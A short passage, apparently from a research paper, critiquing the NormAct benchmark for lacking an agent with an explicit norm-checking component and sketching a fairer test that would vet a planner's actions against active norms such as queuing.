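NormAct did not include an agent with an explicit norm component, so it cannot show whether one would do better. A fair test would keep the same planner and add a separate program that checks its proposed actions against the active norms before they are carried out. That program would need information that the people in the image are standing in a queue, which would have to come from the same kind of model that so often failed to detect it.
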